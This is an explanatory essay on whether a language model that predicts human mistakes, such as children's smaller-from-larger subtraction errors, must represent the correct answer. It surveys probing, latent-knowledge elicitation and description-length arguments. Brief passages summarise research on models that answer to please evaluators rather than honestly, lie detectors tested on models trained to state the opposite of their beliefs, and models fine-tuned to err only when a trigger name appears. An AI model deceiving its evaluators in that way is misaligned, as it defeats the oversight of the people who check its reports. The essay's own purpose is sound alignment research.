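# Whether reproducing a human misconception requires knowing the correct answer

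## The question and the two answers given to it

A common mistake among children learning column subtraction is to skip the borrowing and subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, whichever is on top. Given 182 − 125, a child who does this works from right to left, computes 5 − 2 = 3, 8 − 2 = 6 and 1 − 1 = 0, and writes 63 instead of the correct answer, 57.

Does a machine need to work out 57 to predict that this child will write 63? It could get 63 without computing 57, by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, as the child did. One might still think it needs 57, because 63 is a mistake and a mistake is a departure from something. The same question arises for a chess program that predicts an amateur's bad move, and for a language model that finishes a sentence the way a misinformed person would. The question is practical for language models, the systems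 behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they are trained mostly on text that people wrote, which contains many false statements.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list the mistake as "Smaller-From-Larger" in a long catalogue of children's subtraction errors. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a paper on language models that play the part of young pupils, gives the same procedure as a formula. For a three-digit problem abc − def, the digits of the child's answer are |a − d|, |b − e| and |c − f|, where the bars mean the difference without its sign. For 325 − 74, the formula gives 351 instead of the correct answer, 251.

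A procedure like this is an *error rule*, a step-by-step method with one wrong step that produces the wrong answers. Education researchers call it a "bug" or "mal-rule". Another familiar error rule adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) drew on 67 earlier studies to turn 101 error rules from school mathematics into small computer programs. They are interested in tutoring. A tutor who has worked out the pupil's rule, rather than only seeing that 63 is wrong, can predict what the pupil will write on the next problem and correct the step that causes the trouble.

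### Prediction and loss

A *predictor* is a system trained to give high probability to what a person actually says or does next. Language models start out as predictors of text. Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), describes the training procedure, called next-token prediction. (A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark.) At each position in an enormous body of text, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the *loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

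Suppose the text is a transcript of the child's homework, and the model has reached "182 − 125 =", which is followed by 63. If the model gave 63 a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave 63 only 0.01, because it had put nearly all the probability on 57, the loss is about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make 63 slightly more probable in similar places.

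Nothing in this calculation refers to arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin use "correct answer" to mean the next word in the text at each position, which is 63 on the child's homework and 57 on the teacher's answer sheet. When the text gives no clue about which of many pupils is writing, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of pupils who write it. The loss also depends only on the output probabilities, so two predictors that reach the same probabilities in different ways get the same loss. A low loss on children's homework therefore doesn't show whether the model ever computed 57.

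### Misconceptions, slips and ignorance

People give wrong answers for several reasons, and some kinds are much easier to predict than others. A *misconception* is a stable wrong belief or rule that many people share and that yields predictable wrong answers. A *slip* is a one-off error by someone who has the right belief or rule. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives 7 − 3 = 5 as an example of a slip and notes that experts make them too. Brown and VanLehn distinguish the two by what the person intended. Someone who slips does something unintended, while a child with an error rule intends every step but is mistaken about how subtraction works.

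One wrong answer rarely shows whether a pupil was careless or has a misconception, but a page of answers can. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, includes a pupil who answers eight subtraction problems and gets six wrong. A careless pupil's errors could fall on any of the problems, but this pupil's two right answers are on the only two that need no borrowing. The smaller-from-larger rule reproduces all eight answers, so the right answers are also evidence for the misconception. Three of the six wrong answers come from problems with no zero in them, so trouble with zeros can't explain all the errors.

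Brown and VanLehn were similarly strict. They accepted that an error rule existed only when it had generated all the answers on an entire test, which makes coincidence unlikely. Even so, VanLehn reports 76 error rules for subtraction, found in the work of thousands of pupils with the help of a diagnostic program. *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, a study of more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, likewise traces many of the errors to incorrect strategies rather than misremembered number facts.

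The word "stable" in the definition needs some care, because VanLehn found that pupils sometimes switch from one error rule to another, occasionally in the middle of a test. He proposes that the pupil has a steady but incomplete procedure, gets stuck at the missing step, and patches the gap differently from one problem to the next. A predictor could at best identify where such a pupil goes wrong and the few patches the pupil might try.

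*Ignorance* means that the person has no belief on the matter and guesses. One way to separate ignorance from misconception is to ask people how sure they are. *Confidence versus Performance as Indicator of the Presence of Alternative Conceptions* (Potgieter, Malatje and colleagues, 2010) describes such a scheme, which Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley proposed for physics students in 1999. In this scheme, a wrong answer suggests a misconception if the student's confidence is high and a lack of knowledge if it is low. When Potgieter and colleagues tried the scheme on 33 physics students in South Africa, the raw scores led to inaccurate conclusions. The scheme picked out the right questions only after they had statistically rescaled both the scores and the confidence ratings.

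Confidence may be a worse guide outside the classroom. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) asked survey respondents factual questions about politics, science and the economy, then repeated the questions later. People who had claimed complete certainty about a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, compared with about 0.75 for people who had claimed complete certainty about a falsehood. Graham concludes that most people in the second group never firmly held the false belief and were making what he calls "miseducated" guesses, based on whatever came to mind at the time.

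How a wrong answer arises limits how well anyone, human or machine, could predict it. An error rule determines the exact wrong answer. When a pupil guesses blindly, a predictor can do no better than spread its probability over the possible guesses. Miseducated guesses are somewhere in between in predictability, and quite a lot of what is called popular misconception may consist of them.

### Two tools: probes and fine-tuning

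The output 63 does not show how a model arrived at it, so researchers need other methods. One is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a fact off a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built by Bürger and colleagues that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. A high score means that the information is present in the activations, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, it does not show that the model uses that information to produce its output. For the subtraction example, researchers would train a probe to read 57 off the activations of a model about to write 63.

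*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually with the same loss. One could fine-tune a model that subtracts correctly on the worksheets of children who never borrow, then check whether it can still produce 57.

### Yudkowsky's answer and Kulveit's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, gave one answer in a short post from April 2023, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He wrote that these models are "being trained to *predict* human error," not to imitate it. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make, and who can perform those errors on stage without being equally error-prone herself. On this view, a model that writes 63 is roughly like a good teacher who can see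 that the answer is 57 and also knows what this child will do. A stronger version of the claim holds that a predictor must represent the truth in order to tell when and how people depart from it. Yudkowsky does not say that predicting an error always requires knowing the correct answer.

Jan Kulveit, who also does research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied the next day in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He divides errors into systematic and random ones, which is close to the division between misconceptions and slips. He regards the random ones as more or less unpredictable, like lottery numbers. For the systematic ones, he writes that the simplest way to predict the error would often be to emulate the process that led to it. A model that writes 63 would then be running the child's own rule, or something close to it, and would not need 57.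 Kulveit says "often", and his point is about what is most efficient for a system with limited resources, so his claim allows for errors that a predictor can foresee only by knowing the correct answer.

Whether a model's mistake is evidence of a gap in its knowledge depends on which of these two views is right for that kind of error. Suppose a language model repeats a common falsehood about medicine. If it is in the position of Yudkowsky's actress, it may already have learned the true answer, and a differently worded question might bring it out. Treating the mistake as a gap in its knowledge would then underrate the model. But the model may instead have picked up the same *shortcut* as the people who wrote its training text. A shortcut is a simple rule that is often right and goes wrong in a regular way. In that case, the model may have no better answer to give. Rewording the question would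 then not help, and the developers would have to train the model on material that contains the correct answer.

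## What it means for a predictor to know the correct answer

Suppose a model continues a child's homework with the wrong answer, 63. Saying that it knew the correct answer, 57, could mean at least five different things, and a model can know the answer in one sense but not in another.

### Five senses of knowing

In the weakest sense, the model knows the answer if it gives 57 under some other prompt, for instance when "Answer key" appears at the top of the page. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a language model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. This is easy to test, but because the test uses a different prompt, it doesn't show whether anything inside the model represented 57 while the model was writing 63.

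A more demanding sense of knowing is that 57 is *encoded* at that moment, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's activations instead of its output. They point out that this works only if the model can evaluate the truth of its input and actively does so. A model that can subtract may not do so on a page where the child's rule is enough to predict the next number.

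Researchers can also alter the model, for example by adding a vector to its activations or fine-tuning it on a few correct worksheets. If a small change makes it write 57 on the child's homework, one may say that it knows the answer. But a change can also teach the model an answer it didn't know. To show that the model already knew the answer, the effect of fine-tuning on ten worksheets should carry over to problems that weren't on them, and the same fine-tuning should fail on a model that never learned to subtract.

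In a stronger sense, a model knows the correct answer to 182 − 125 if it uses that answer, 57, to compute the child's answer, 63. A model could do this because the child takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which always gives the correct answer plus twice the shortfall in each column where the bottom digit is larger. In 182 − 125 only the units column falls short, by 3, and 57 + 2 × 3 = 63. In 325 − 74 the tens column falls short by 50, and 251 + 2 × 50 = 351. A model that worked this way would give the same answers as one that followed the child's method. To tell them apart, a researcher could overwrite the encoded 57 with 58 and see whether the output changes from 63 to 64. If the output stays at 63, then 57 may be present in the activations, but the model doesn't use it to compute 63.

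Finally, the model may treat 57 as correct, and not just as one answer that people give. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that belief differs from other representations in having truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective. A story might describe a child who has 182 marbles, gives away 125, writes that 63 are left, and then counts them. A model that treats 57 as correct should predict that the child counts 57, even if the story says that nearly everyone in the class wrote 63.

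The order from weak to strong is only rough. A model fine-tuned until it writes only children's answers might still compute the correct answer, 57, before writing the child's answer, 63, even though no prompt would get it to write 57.

### Three hard cases

A lookup table could list the most common wrong answer to each of the 405,450 subtraction problems that have two three-digit numbers and no negative result. It would predict children's errors fairly well, but it would not have the correct answer, 57, in any of the five senses. An engineer could change the entry from 63 to 57, but then the 57 would come from the engineer. If the table had a second column for teachers' answers, it would give 57 under a different prompt, but looking up the child's answer would not involve that column. A system's right answer under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how it produced the wrong answer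 under another.

A network that encodes the digits of 182 and 125, but not their difference, is harder to classify. A probe might still read 57 from its activations by doing the subtraction itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

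Their remedy is the *control task*. They trained probes to read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict it. Nothing in ELMo corresponds to the random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*. A small neural network used as a probe was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech but also 92.8% accurate on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, did almost as well on parts of speech (97.2%) but memorised far fewer of the random labels (71.2%), so its selectivity was 26 points.

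Control tasks are still the standard precaution, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the way to check a high score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, questions the assumption that random labels measure only what the probe itself has learned. It tested a new kind of probe that was the least selective on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

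For subtraction there is a more specific problem. Even a linear probe can subtract, provided that the activations encode the digits in a form it can add up:

100 × (1 − 1) + 10 × (8 − 2) + (2 − 5) = 0 + 60 − 3 = 57

A linear probe can compute the correct answer to 182 − 125 as a weighted sum of the digits, without borrowing. The child's answer is harder for the probe because it depends on which digit in each column is larger, and a weighted sum can't express that. So a linear probe could find the correct answer in a network that computes only the child's. A control task with random answers would not reveal that the probe was doing the subtraction itself, because the probe would fail on random answers and therefore appear selective. A better check would be to train the same kind of probe to recover the sum, 182 + 125 = 307, which a predictor of subtraction homework doesn't need to compute.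 If the probe recovers 307 as easily as 57, its success shows only that the network represents the digits.

The last hard case is a model that holds 57 and 63 as candidate answers without marking either as correct. Ordinary training could easily produce such a model, because it rewards matching how often pupils give each answer. The model encodes 57, and a prompt about a teacher would probably elicit it. But if the model gave 57 a higher probability, that would reflect only how many pupils get the problem right.

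Could a researcher find a mark of correctness by looking for something that behaves logically? Burns and colleagues proposed roughly this. They pair each question with two opposite answers and train a probe to give them probabilities p and q, without telling it which answer is right. The probe's penalty for each pair is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For instance, a probe could always give 1 to the answer that a child with the smaller-from-larger rule would write, and 0 to the other. Both terms would then be zero, but the probe would have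 found the misconception instead of the truth.

### Truth, popular opinion and expert opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also showed this going wrong when they gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert with whom everyone agrees, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her. Probes trained without labels detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations contained both, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

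Training a probe on correct labels avoids this failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe tracks truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that researchers need training statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and that for such statements, being true nearly always coincides with being believed by most Westerners or being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that tracks any of these properties gets the same high score. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which itself relies on truth probes, acknowledges that they probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective fact.

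Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion by testing it on problems that most children get wrong. Truth is harder to distinguish from expert opinion, since experts rarely get subtraction wrong. Historical beliefs allow a partial test, because educated people once believed things that are now known to be false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they would have rejected. The two probes' directions in the model's activations were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). So the truth probe wasn't simply tracking what people of that era believed. It could still have been tracking what experts say now, and Sturgeon and colleagues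 allow that such probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

A similar difficulty affects training. Suppose developers want a model to report what it believes, and they reward it for answers they judge correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no method based only on the model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if every judgement during training was right. A model that gives the answers its evaluators would accept earns the same reward as an honest one, and the two give different answers only later, on questions where the evaluators are wrong.

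### Criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's response is to ask for several things at once. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. A candidate for this role should meet four criteria, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the tag is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
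- *Coherence*: the tag respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If "182 − 125 = 57" counts as true, then its negation should count as false and "57 + 125 = 182" as true.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the tag works across subjects, from subtraction to the locations of cities.
- *Use*: the model relies on the tag in producing its output, so that flipping the tag changes what it writes in the way a changed belief would.

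They had found in earlier work that accuracy alone is a poor guide. A published probe scored over 80% on common facts, but between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences containing "not". Of the criteria, use comes closest to requiring that the predictor compute 63 by way of 57. It is slightly stricter, since the tag has to play the role of a belief and not just affect the output somehow.

Recent evidence on coherence and use is fairly encouraging. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct, and trained a probe on the activations. The probe scored 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked whether the answer was *in*correct, the same probe's score fell to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 after they removed from the probe a handful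 of directions that vary with the instruction, which they could identify without knowing any right answers. Pushing the activations along the original probe's direction also shifted the models towards the verdict "correct", while pushing in random directions had almost no effect. However, these models were judging answers on request, which is a different task from predicting what a child will write.

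The evidence for uniformity looks weaker. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the direction that best separates true from false depends on the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria outside their original subject, to emotion-like states in language models, and also finds the best support for the use criterion and no adequate case for uniformity.

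Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to examine models' internal workings partly because, in 2024, the behaviour of language models seemed too limited to reveal stable beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) argue for using behaviour as evidence of belief. They put each of 500 cases to a model in 16 ways, asking for probabilities, decisions or bets. One set of cases concerned whether a patient has kidney disease. From some of the replies they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies. This worked well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones, which is good evidence that a capable model's answers are consistent with one another. But a degree of belief inferred this way could still follow expert opinion, and the method doesn't show how a model computed any of its answers.

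For now, it seems wise to be cautious about what probes can establish. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors, including probes, on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

### What absence looks like

If a probe fails to find 57, the model may lack it, or the probe may be reading the wrong part of the model. The failure is better evidence that the model lacks it if the same probe works well in general and goes wrong exactly where the model does. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a case close to this one. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, from scratch on artificial word problems with correct solutions. In a typical problem, several quantities depend on one another and the question asks for one of them.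 For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the shortest solution computes X and then Y, without computing E.

One of their probes used the model's activations to predict whether the answer required a given quantity. They had to adjust the model's input layer slightly to ask about particular quantities, so they ran the same procedure on an untrained network to check that the adjustment alone didn't explain the probe's accuracy. The probe was right at least about 90% of the time on most sets of problems. But the models sometimes computed an unnecessary quantity, like E, and the probe usually made the same mistake, classing between 51% and 83% of these quantities as necessary, depending on the set of problems. In most of these cases, there was no sign that the model had a correct plan and failed to follow it.

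The result for wrong solutions is less clear. In these, the model typically tried to compute a quantity before it had what it needed. Ye and colleagues say that these errors stem mainly from mistakes in the model's internal state, but a probe for whether the quantity was ready to compute matched the model's mistake in only 23% to 43% of cases, and a probe for whether it was both ready and necessary did so in 39% to 60%. The probes often still detected the correct answer when the model went wrong. The errors were also in choosing the next step, not in arithmetic, and the models had not learned them from people. The experiment shows that a model can make a mistake with no detectable right answer behind it, but this can't be assumed for every mistake.

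### What the two views assert and deny

On the strong version of Yudkowsky's view, a model that predicts 63 encodes 57, uses it to reach 63, and treats 57 as correct. Kulveit's view implies that none of this is necessary when a model can apply the child's rule from start to finish. His view is also consistent with the same model writing 57 under a different prompt or after a little fine-tuning, since a model trained on both children's homework and answer keys would have learned to predict both. Rewording the question is the easiest experiment to run, but it therefore does little to decide between the two views.

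Probing and overwriting the model's activations could provide more evidence, and the results could partly support both sides. If a careful probe found the correct answer, 57, in the activations, but overwriting it left the model's prediction of 63 unchanged, Yudkowsky would be right that the model had worked out the correct answer. Kulveit would also be right that the model had not needed that answer to predict the child's.

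## Errors that depend on the correct answer and errors that do not

In this section, f(x) is the correct answer to a problem x, and h(x) is the answer a particular person gives. If x is 182 − 125 and the person is a child who never borrows, f(x) is 57 and h(x) is 63. Training rewards a predictor only for getting h right, so the dispute between Yudkowsky and Kulveit is partly about the mathematical question of when computing h requires computing f. That depends on whether the person works out a wrong answer without first finding the correct one, distorts the correct one, or copies someone else's wrong answer.

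### Bypassing, distorting and copying

A child who makes the smaller-from-larger error gets 63 directly from the digits of the problem, without first working out the correct answer, 57. Much of the early evidence that pupils make errors in this way comes from work on BUGGY, a computer game for training teachers. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe it in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*. The program plays a pupil with a hidden error rule. The teachers set it problems until they think they have found the rule, then must answer five new problems as the pupil would.

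BUGGY represents subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in one column or borrowing from a zero. Each correct procedure has two or three faulty versions on average, and the program simulates a pupil by running a faulty version in place of the correct one. With the smaller-from-larger bug, which subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 15300 − 9522 comes out as 14222. The program produces this error without computing the correct answer, 5778.

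Real pupils can be just as regular. Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added to ten or more, he wrote the digit he should have carried and forgot the other. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191 instead of 4803. Anyone who knew his rule could have predicted his answer without working out the correct one.

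Algebra has similar error rules, many of which Payne and Squibb catalogued in 1990. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned some of them into a program for *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. In the equation 3x = 12, for example, x is 4. A pupil who forgets to divide the right-hand side writes 12, one who adds the two numbers writes 15, one who subtracts 12 from 3 writes −9, and one who divides the wrong way round writes 3/12, or 1/4. All four pupils can reach their wrong answers without finding 4.

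Other errors *distort* the correct answer. Suppose someone adds correctly and then raises the first digit of the sum by one, so that 47 + 25 = 72 becomes 82. Lowering that digit by one recovers the correct sum, so any method of predicting this error can easily be turned into a method of adding. Predicting the error therefore can't be much easier than adding.

This argument doesn't work for the child's 63, because the child also writes 63 for 185 − 122, where it is correct. No calculation that starts from 63 alone can recover the correct answer in both cases.

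Even when an error is a distortion, the system need not compute the correct answer first. It could add an extra 1 in the tens column, compute 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, and arrive at 82 directly. A probe could then easily recover the correct answer, 72, from the activations by subtracting 10 from 82, even though the system never used 72.

Whether a predictor needs the correct answer also depends on what the predictor can observe. Someone whose watch runs ten minutes fast will say that it is ten past three when it is three o'clock. To predict this from the position of the sun, one has to work out the real time and add ten minutes, but anyone who can see the watch can just read it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built errors that resemble distortions into language models by fine-tuning them to err systematically only when the name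 "Bob" appears in the prompt.

Finally, people *copy* wrong answers whole. Someone who has heard that the capital of Australia is Sydney may repeat it. A predictor has to store "Sydney" for this question, but it needs no information about Canberra. Brown and colleagues give an example from arithmetic, a pupil who believes that 8 + 7 is 17. Unlike an error rule, an isolated copied error does little to help predict answers to other questions, so a predictor has to learn such errors more or less one at a time.

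### Predicting what someone says and predicting that it is wrong

A system can predict a mistake without registering that it is a mistake. For example, the smaller-from-larger procedure, which subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, gives 63 for both 182 − 125 and 185 − 122. The first answer is wrong and the second is right, but nothing in the procedure distinguishes them.

If a system could make both predictions about a true-or-false question, they would together fix the truth:

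| The person answers | The person is | The statement is |
|---|---|---|
| "true" | right | true |
| "true" | wrong | false |
| "false" | right | false |
| "false" | wrong | true |

A system that predicts both what people say about such statements and whether those people are wrong has enough information to tell true statements from false ones. A linear probe might still fail to find the truth in it, because whether a statement is true depends on the combination of the two predictions, and a weighted sum of them can't express that.

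On open-ended questions, the two predictions don't generally determine the correct answer. Knowing that 63 is wrong rules out only 63. Someone who also knew the child's rule could narrow down the possibilities. For three-digit problems with no negative result, this child writes 63 only if the correct answer is 57 or 63, so if 63 is wrong, the correct answer must be 57. But if the child writes 263 and is wrong, the correct answer could be 257, 143 or 137.

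A test by Chen and colleagues shows the same gap. They tell a language model that a student has a certain misconception, such as √(a² + b²) = a + b, and ask it to predict the student's answer to a problem. If a is 3 and b is 4, the student's answer is 7. The model knows from the prompt that the student is mistaken, but the correct answer, 5, doesn't follow from that or from the 7. In a harder version, the model sees an example of a student's wrong answer and has to infer the misconception. Knowing the correct answer might help there, because the model could use it to find the step that went wrong.

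Comparing a person's answer with the correct answer always shows whether the person is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes for the answer a model is about to give to a three-digit addition problem and for the true sum, and then a test of whether the two signals together predict that the model is wrong.

But a system can also predict that someone will be wrong without having the correct answer. Suppose the children's homework includes the teacher's marks, so that a predictor has to foresee the cross next to 63. The predictor only needs to check whether any column has a smaller digit on top. Of the 100 pairs of a top digit and a bottom digit, 45 have the smaller digit on top and need borrowing. In the other 55, smaller-from-larger gives the right digit. Over all 405,450 three-digit problems with no negative result, the child gets 136,125 right,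 or about a third, and this check predicts every tick and cross.

If a probe could predict from a model's activations that a pupil was about to make a mistake, it might only be detecting the model's representation of whether the problem needs borrowing. The probe's success would not show that the model had worked out the right answer and compared it with the pupil's.

### The cost of storing an error

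Many human errors are small departures from a correct method, so a predictor might save space by storing the method once and each error as a change to it. This is one argument for thinking that predictors represent the truth.

Description lengths make this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of h, written K(h), is the length of the shortest program that produces h. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) gives the standard definition of the conditional version, K(h | f), as the length of the shortest program that produces h when given f as an extra input. K(h | f) can't be much larger than K(h), because a program can always ignore the extra input. So if a system already stores f, adding the error never takes much more space than storing the error on its own, and it may take far less.

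If the system doesn't already store f, it has to pay for f as well. A basic theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the chain rule, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out, implies that

K(f) + K(h | f) ≈ K(h) + K(f | h)

where the two sides differ by at most a small logarithmic term. The left-hand side is the cost of storing the correct method and then the error as a change to it. Storing the error alone costs K(h), so going by way of the truth costs an extra K(f | h), which is the cost of describing the correct method to a system that already has the error.

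The extra information that a system reproducing an error would need to give the correct answer is a reasonable measure of how closely the error depends on the truth. The person who raises the first digit of every sum needs almost none, because the instruction "lower the first digit by one" is very short. Someone who believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney needs nearly as much as it takes to store "Canberra" from scratch. The smaller-from-larger error is in between. A system that has the child's rule already works through the columns and finds differences between digits, but it would need a description of borrowing.

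For a predictor trained only on the homework of children who never borrow, storing the child's rule alone takes less storage. That rule needs only a line or two, while the correct method also has to cover what to do when the top digit is too small and what to do if the next digit is a zero. Errors that simplify the correct method seem to be common. In their study of ten-year-olds, Young and O'Shea (1981) made simple changes to a model of correct subtraction, such as leaving out a rule or including one from a different task. These changes accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that didn't come from misremembered number facts.

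A predictor that has already learned to subtract, perhaps from textbooks and answer keys, can store the same error in fewer bits as a change to the correct procedure. Brown and VanLehn's theory of how such errors arise allows a rough estimate of K(h | f). They write correct subtraction as twelve rules. If the rule for borrowing is deleted, the pupil has to patch the gap, and the theory includes ten kinds of patch, called repairs. For example, swapping the two digits produces smaller-from-larger, while giving up leaves the problem unfinished. Choosing one of twelve rules to delete and one of ten repairs gives 120 combinations, so specifying one takes just under seven bits, assuming the system already has the list of repairs. Describing the child's rule from scratch would take many more bits, because it would have to include how to move from column to column and find the difference between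 two digits.

So storing the truth can save space, but this doesn't show that the system computes the correct answer whenever it predicts the error. The edited procedure shares most of its method with correct subtraction, but it goes from 182 − 125 to 63 without producing 57. A system that stored the error this way could write 57 on an answer key by restoring the missing rule, so it would know the answer in the weak sense that it could give that answer under another prompt.

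One reason not to rely too heavily on description lengths is that they depend on the programming language. In Python, correct subtraction is just `a-b`, and the child's rule is longer because it has to split the numbers into digits. Description lengths also ignore how long a program takes to run, which was part of Kulveit's point about limited resources. And training isn't guaranteed to find the shortest program. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that models trained on wrong final answers alone failed to learn the error rules behind them, even though the rules are short.

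### Why behaviour alone can't show how a system predicts an error

Observers often disagree about someone's error because they haven't seen enough answers. One team of teachers playing BUGGY saw the simulated pupil answer 13 to 17 + 5. After trying some similar problems, they decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit in the same column, so 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. One more problem, 21 + 39, was enough to show that they were wrong, because their rule gives 51 and the pupil answered 15. Adding up all the digits fits both answers.

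If two systems compute the same h in different ways, testing them on more problems can't show which is which. This is the case with the child's own rule and the method that adds twice the shortfall to the correct answer. Another example is the pupil who solves 3x = 12 by dividing 3 by 12 and gets 1/4, which is also the result of solving the equation correctly and then taking the reciprocal. A predictor could use either method for every equation of this form, and an observer who saw only its answers couldn't tell which.

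One can describe any set of answers as "truth plus bias", whatever one takes the truth to be. If h(x) is the child's answer to problem x and g is any function, the bias is h(x) − g(x). When g is correct subtraction, the bias is twice the shortfall in each column that needs borrowing. When g(x) is a random number for each problem, the bias has no simple pattern, but g plus the bias still reproduces all the child's answers.

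Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a parallel result about preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person is trying to achieve. They describe the person with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the behaviour.

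Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to find the right one, though it would rule out a random g with an enormous bias. Given a reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. In another, the person wants only to perform exactly these actions, and does so perfectly. They also show that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity. For example, someone who usually wins at cards might want to win and be fairly good at it, or might want to lose and be systematically bad at getting what they want.

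They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. One might object that the shortest program for someone's behaviour could contain the person's real goals and biases. The absurd explanations are simple because one can build them from this program, so they would also contain the goals, though not labelled as goals.

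Much of this also applies to mistaken answers. The first theorem carries over directly, with a candidate truth in place of the reward function and a bias in place of the planner. The simplicity result carries over too, because "the system has no correct answer and just computes h" is always about as simple as any explanation of the answers, so a preference for simplicity never requires us to say that the system also has the truth. But the same objection applies. If h is the sum with its first digit raised by one, the shortest program for h may well contain ordinary addition, whether or not anyone calls it "the truth". The card player also has an equivalent on true-or-false questions, where someone with mostly true beliefs who reports them honestly gives the same answers as someone with mostly false beliefs who always says the opposite of what they believe.

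The parallel is weaker in two respects. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is, because one can't tell what people want from their behaviour, however much of it one observes, without some assumption about how rational they are. First, anyone can find the answer to 182 − 125 by working it out or counting marbles. Second, researchers studying a predictor already have f, so they don't have to infer it from the child's answers and only need to find out whether the predictor has it too.

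The other difference is that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour. Researchers can also probe and alter a model's activations, which can help them distinguish two systems that give identical answers. Telling such systems apart is hardest on questions that nobody has answered yet, because researchers have no correct answers to train a probe on.

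## The argument that predicting mistakes requires the truth

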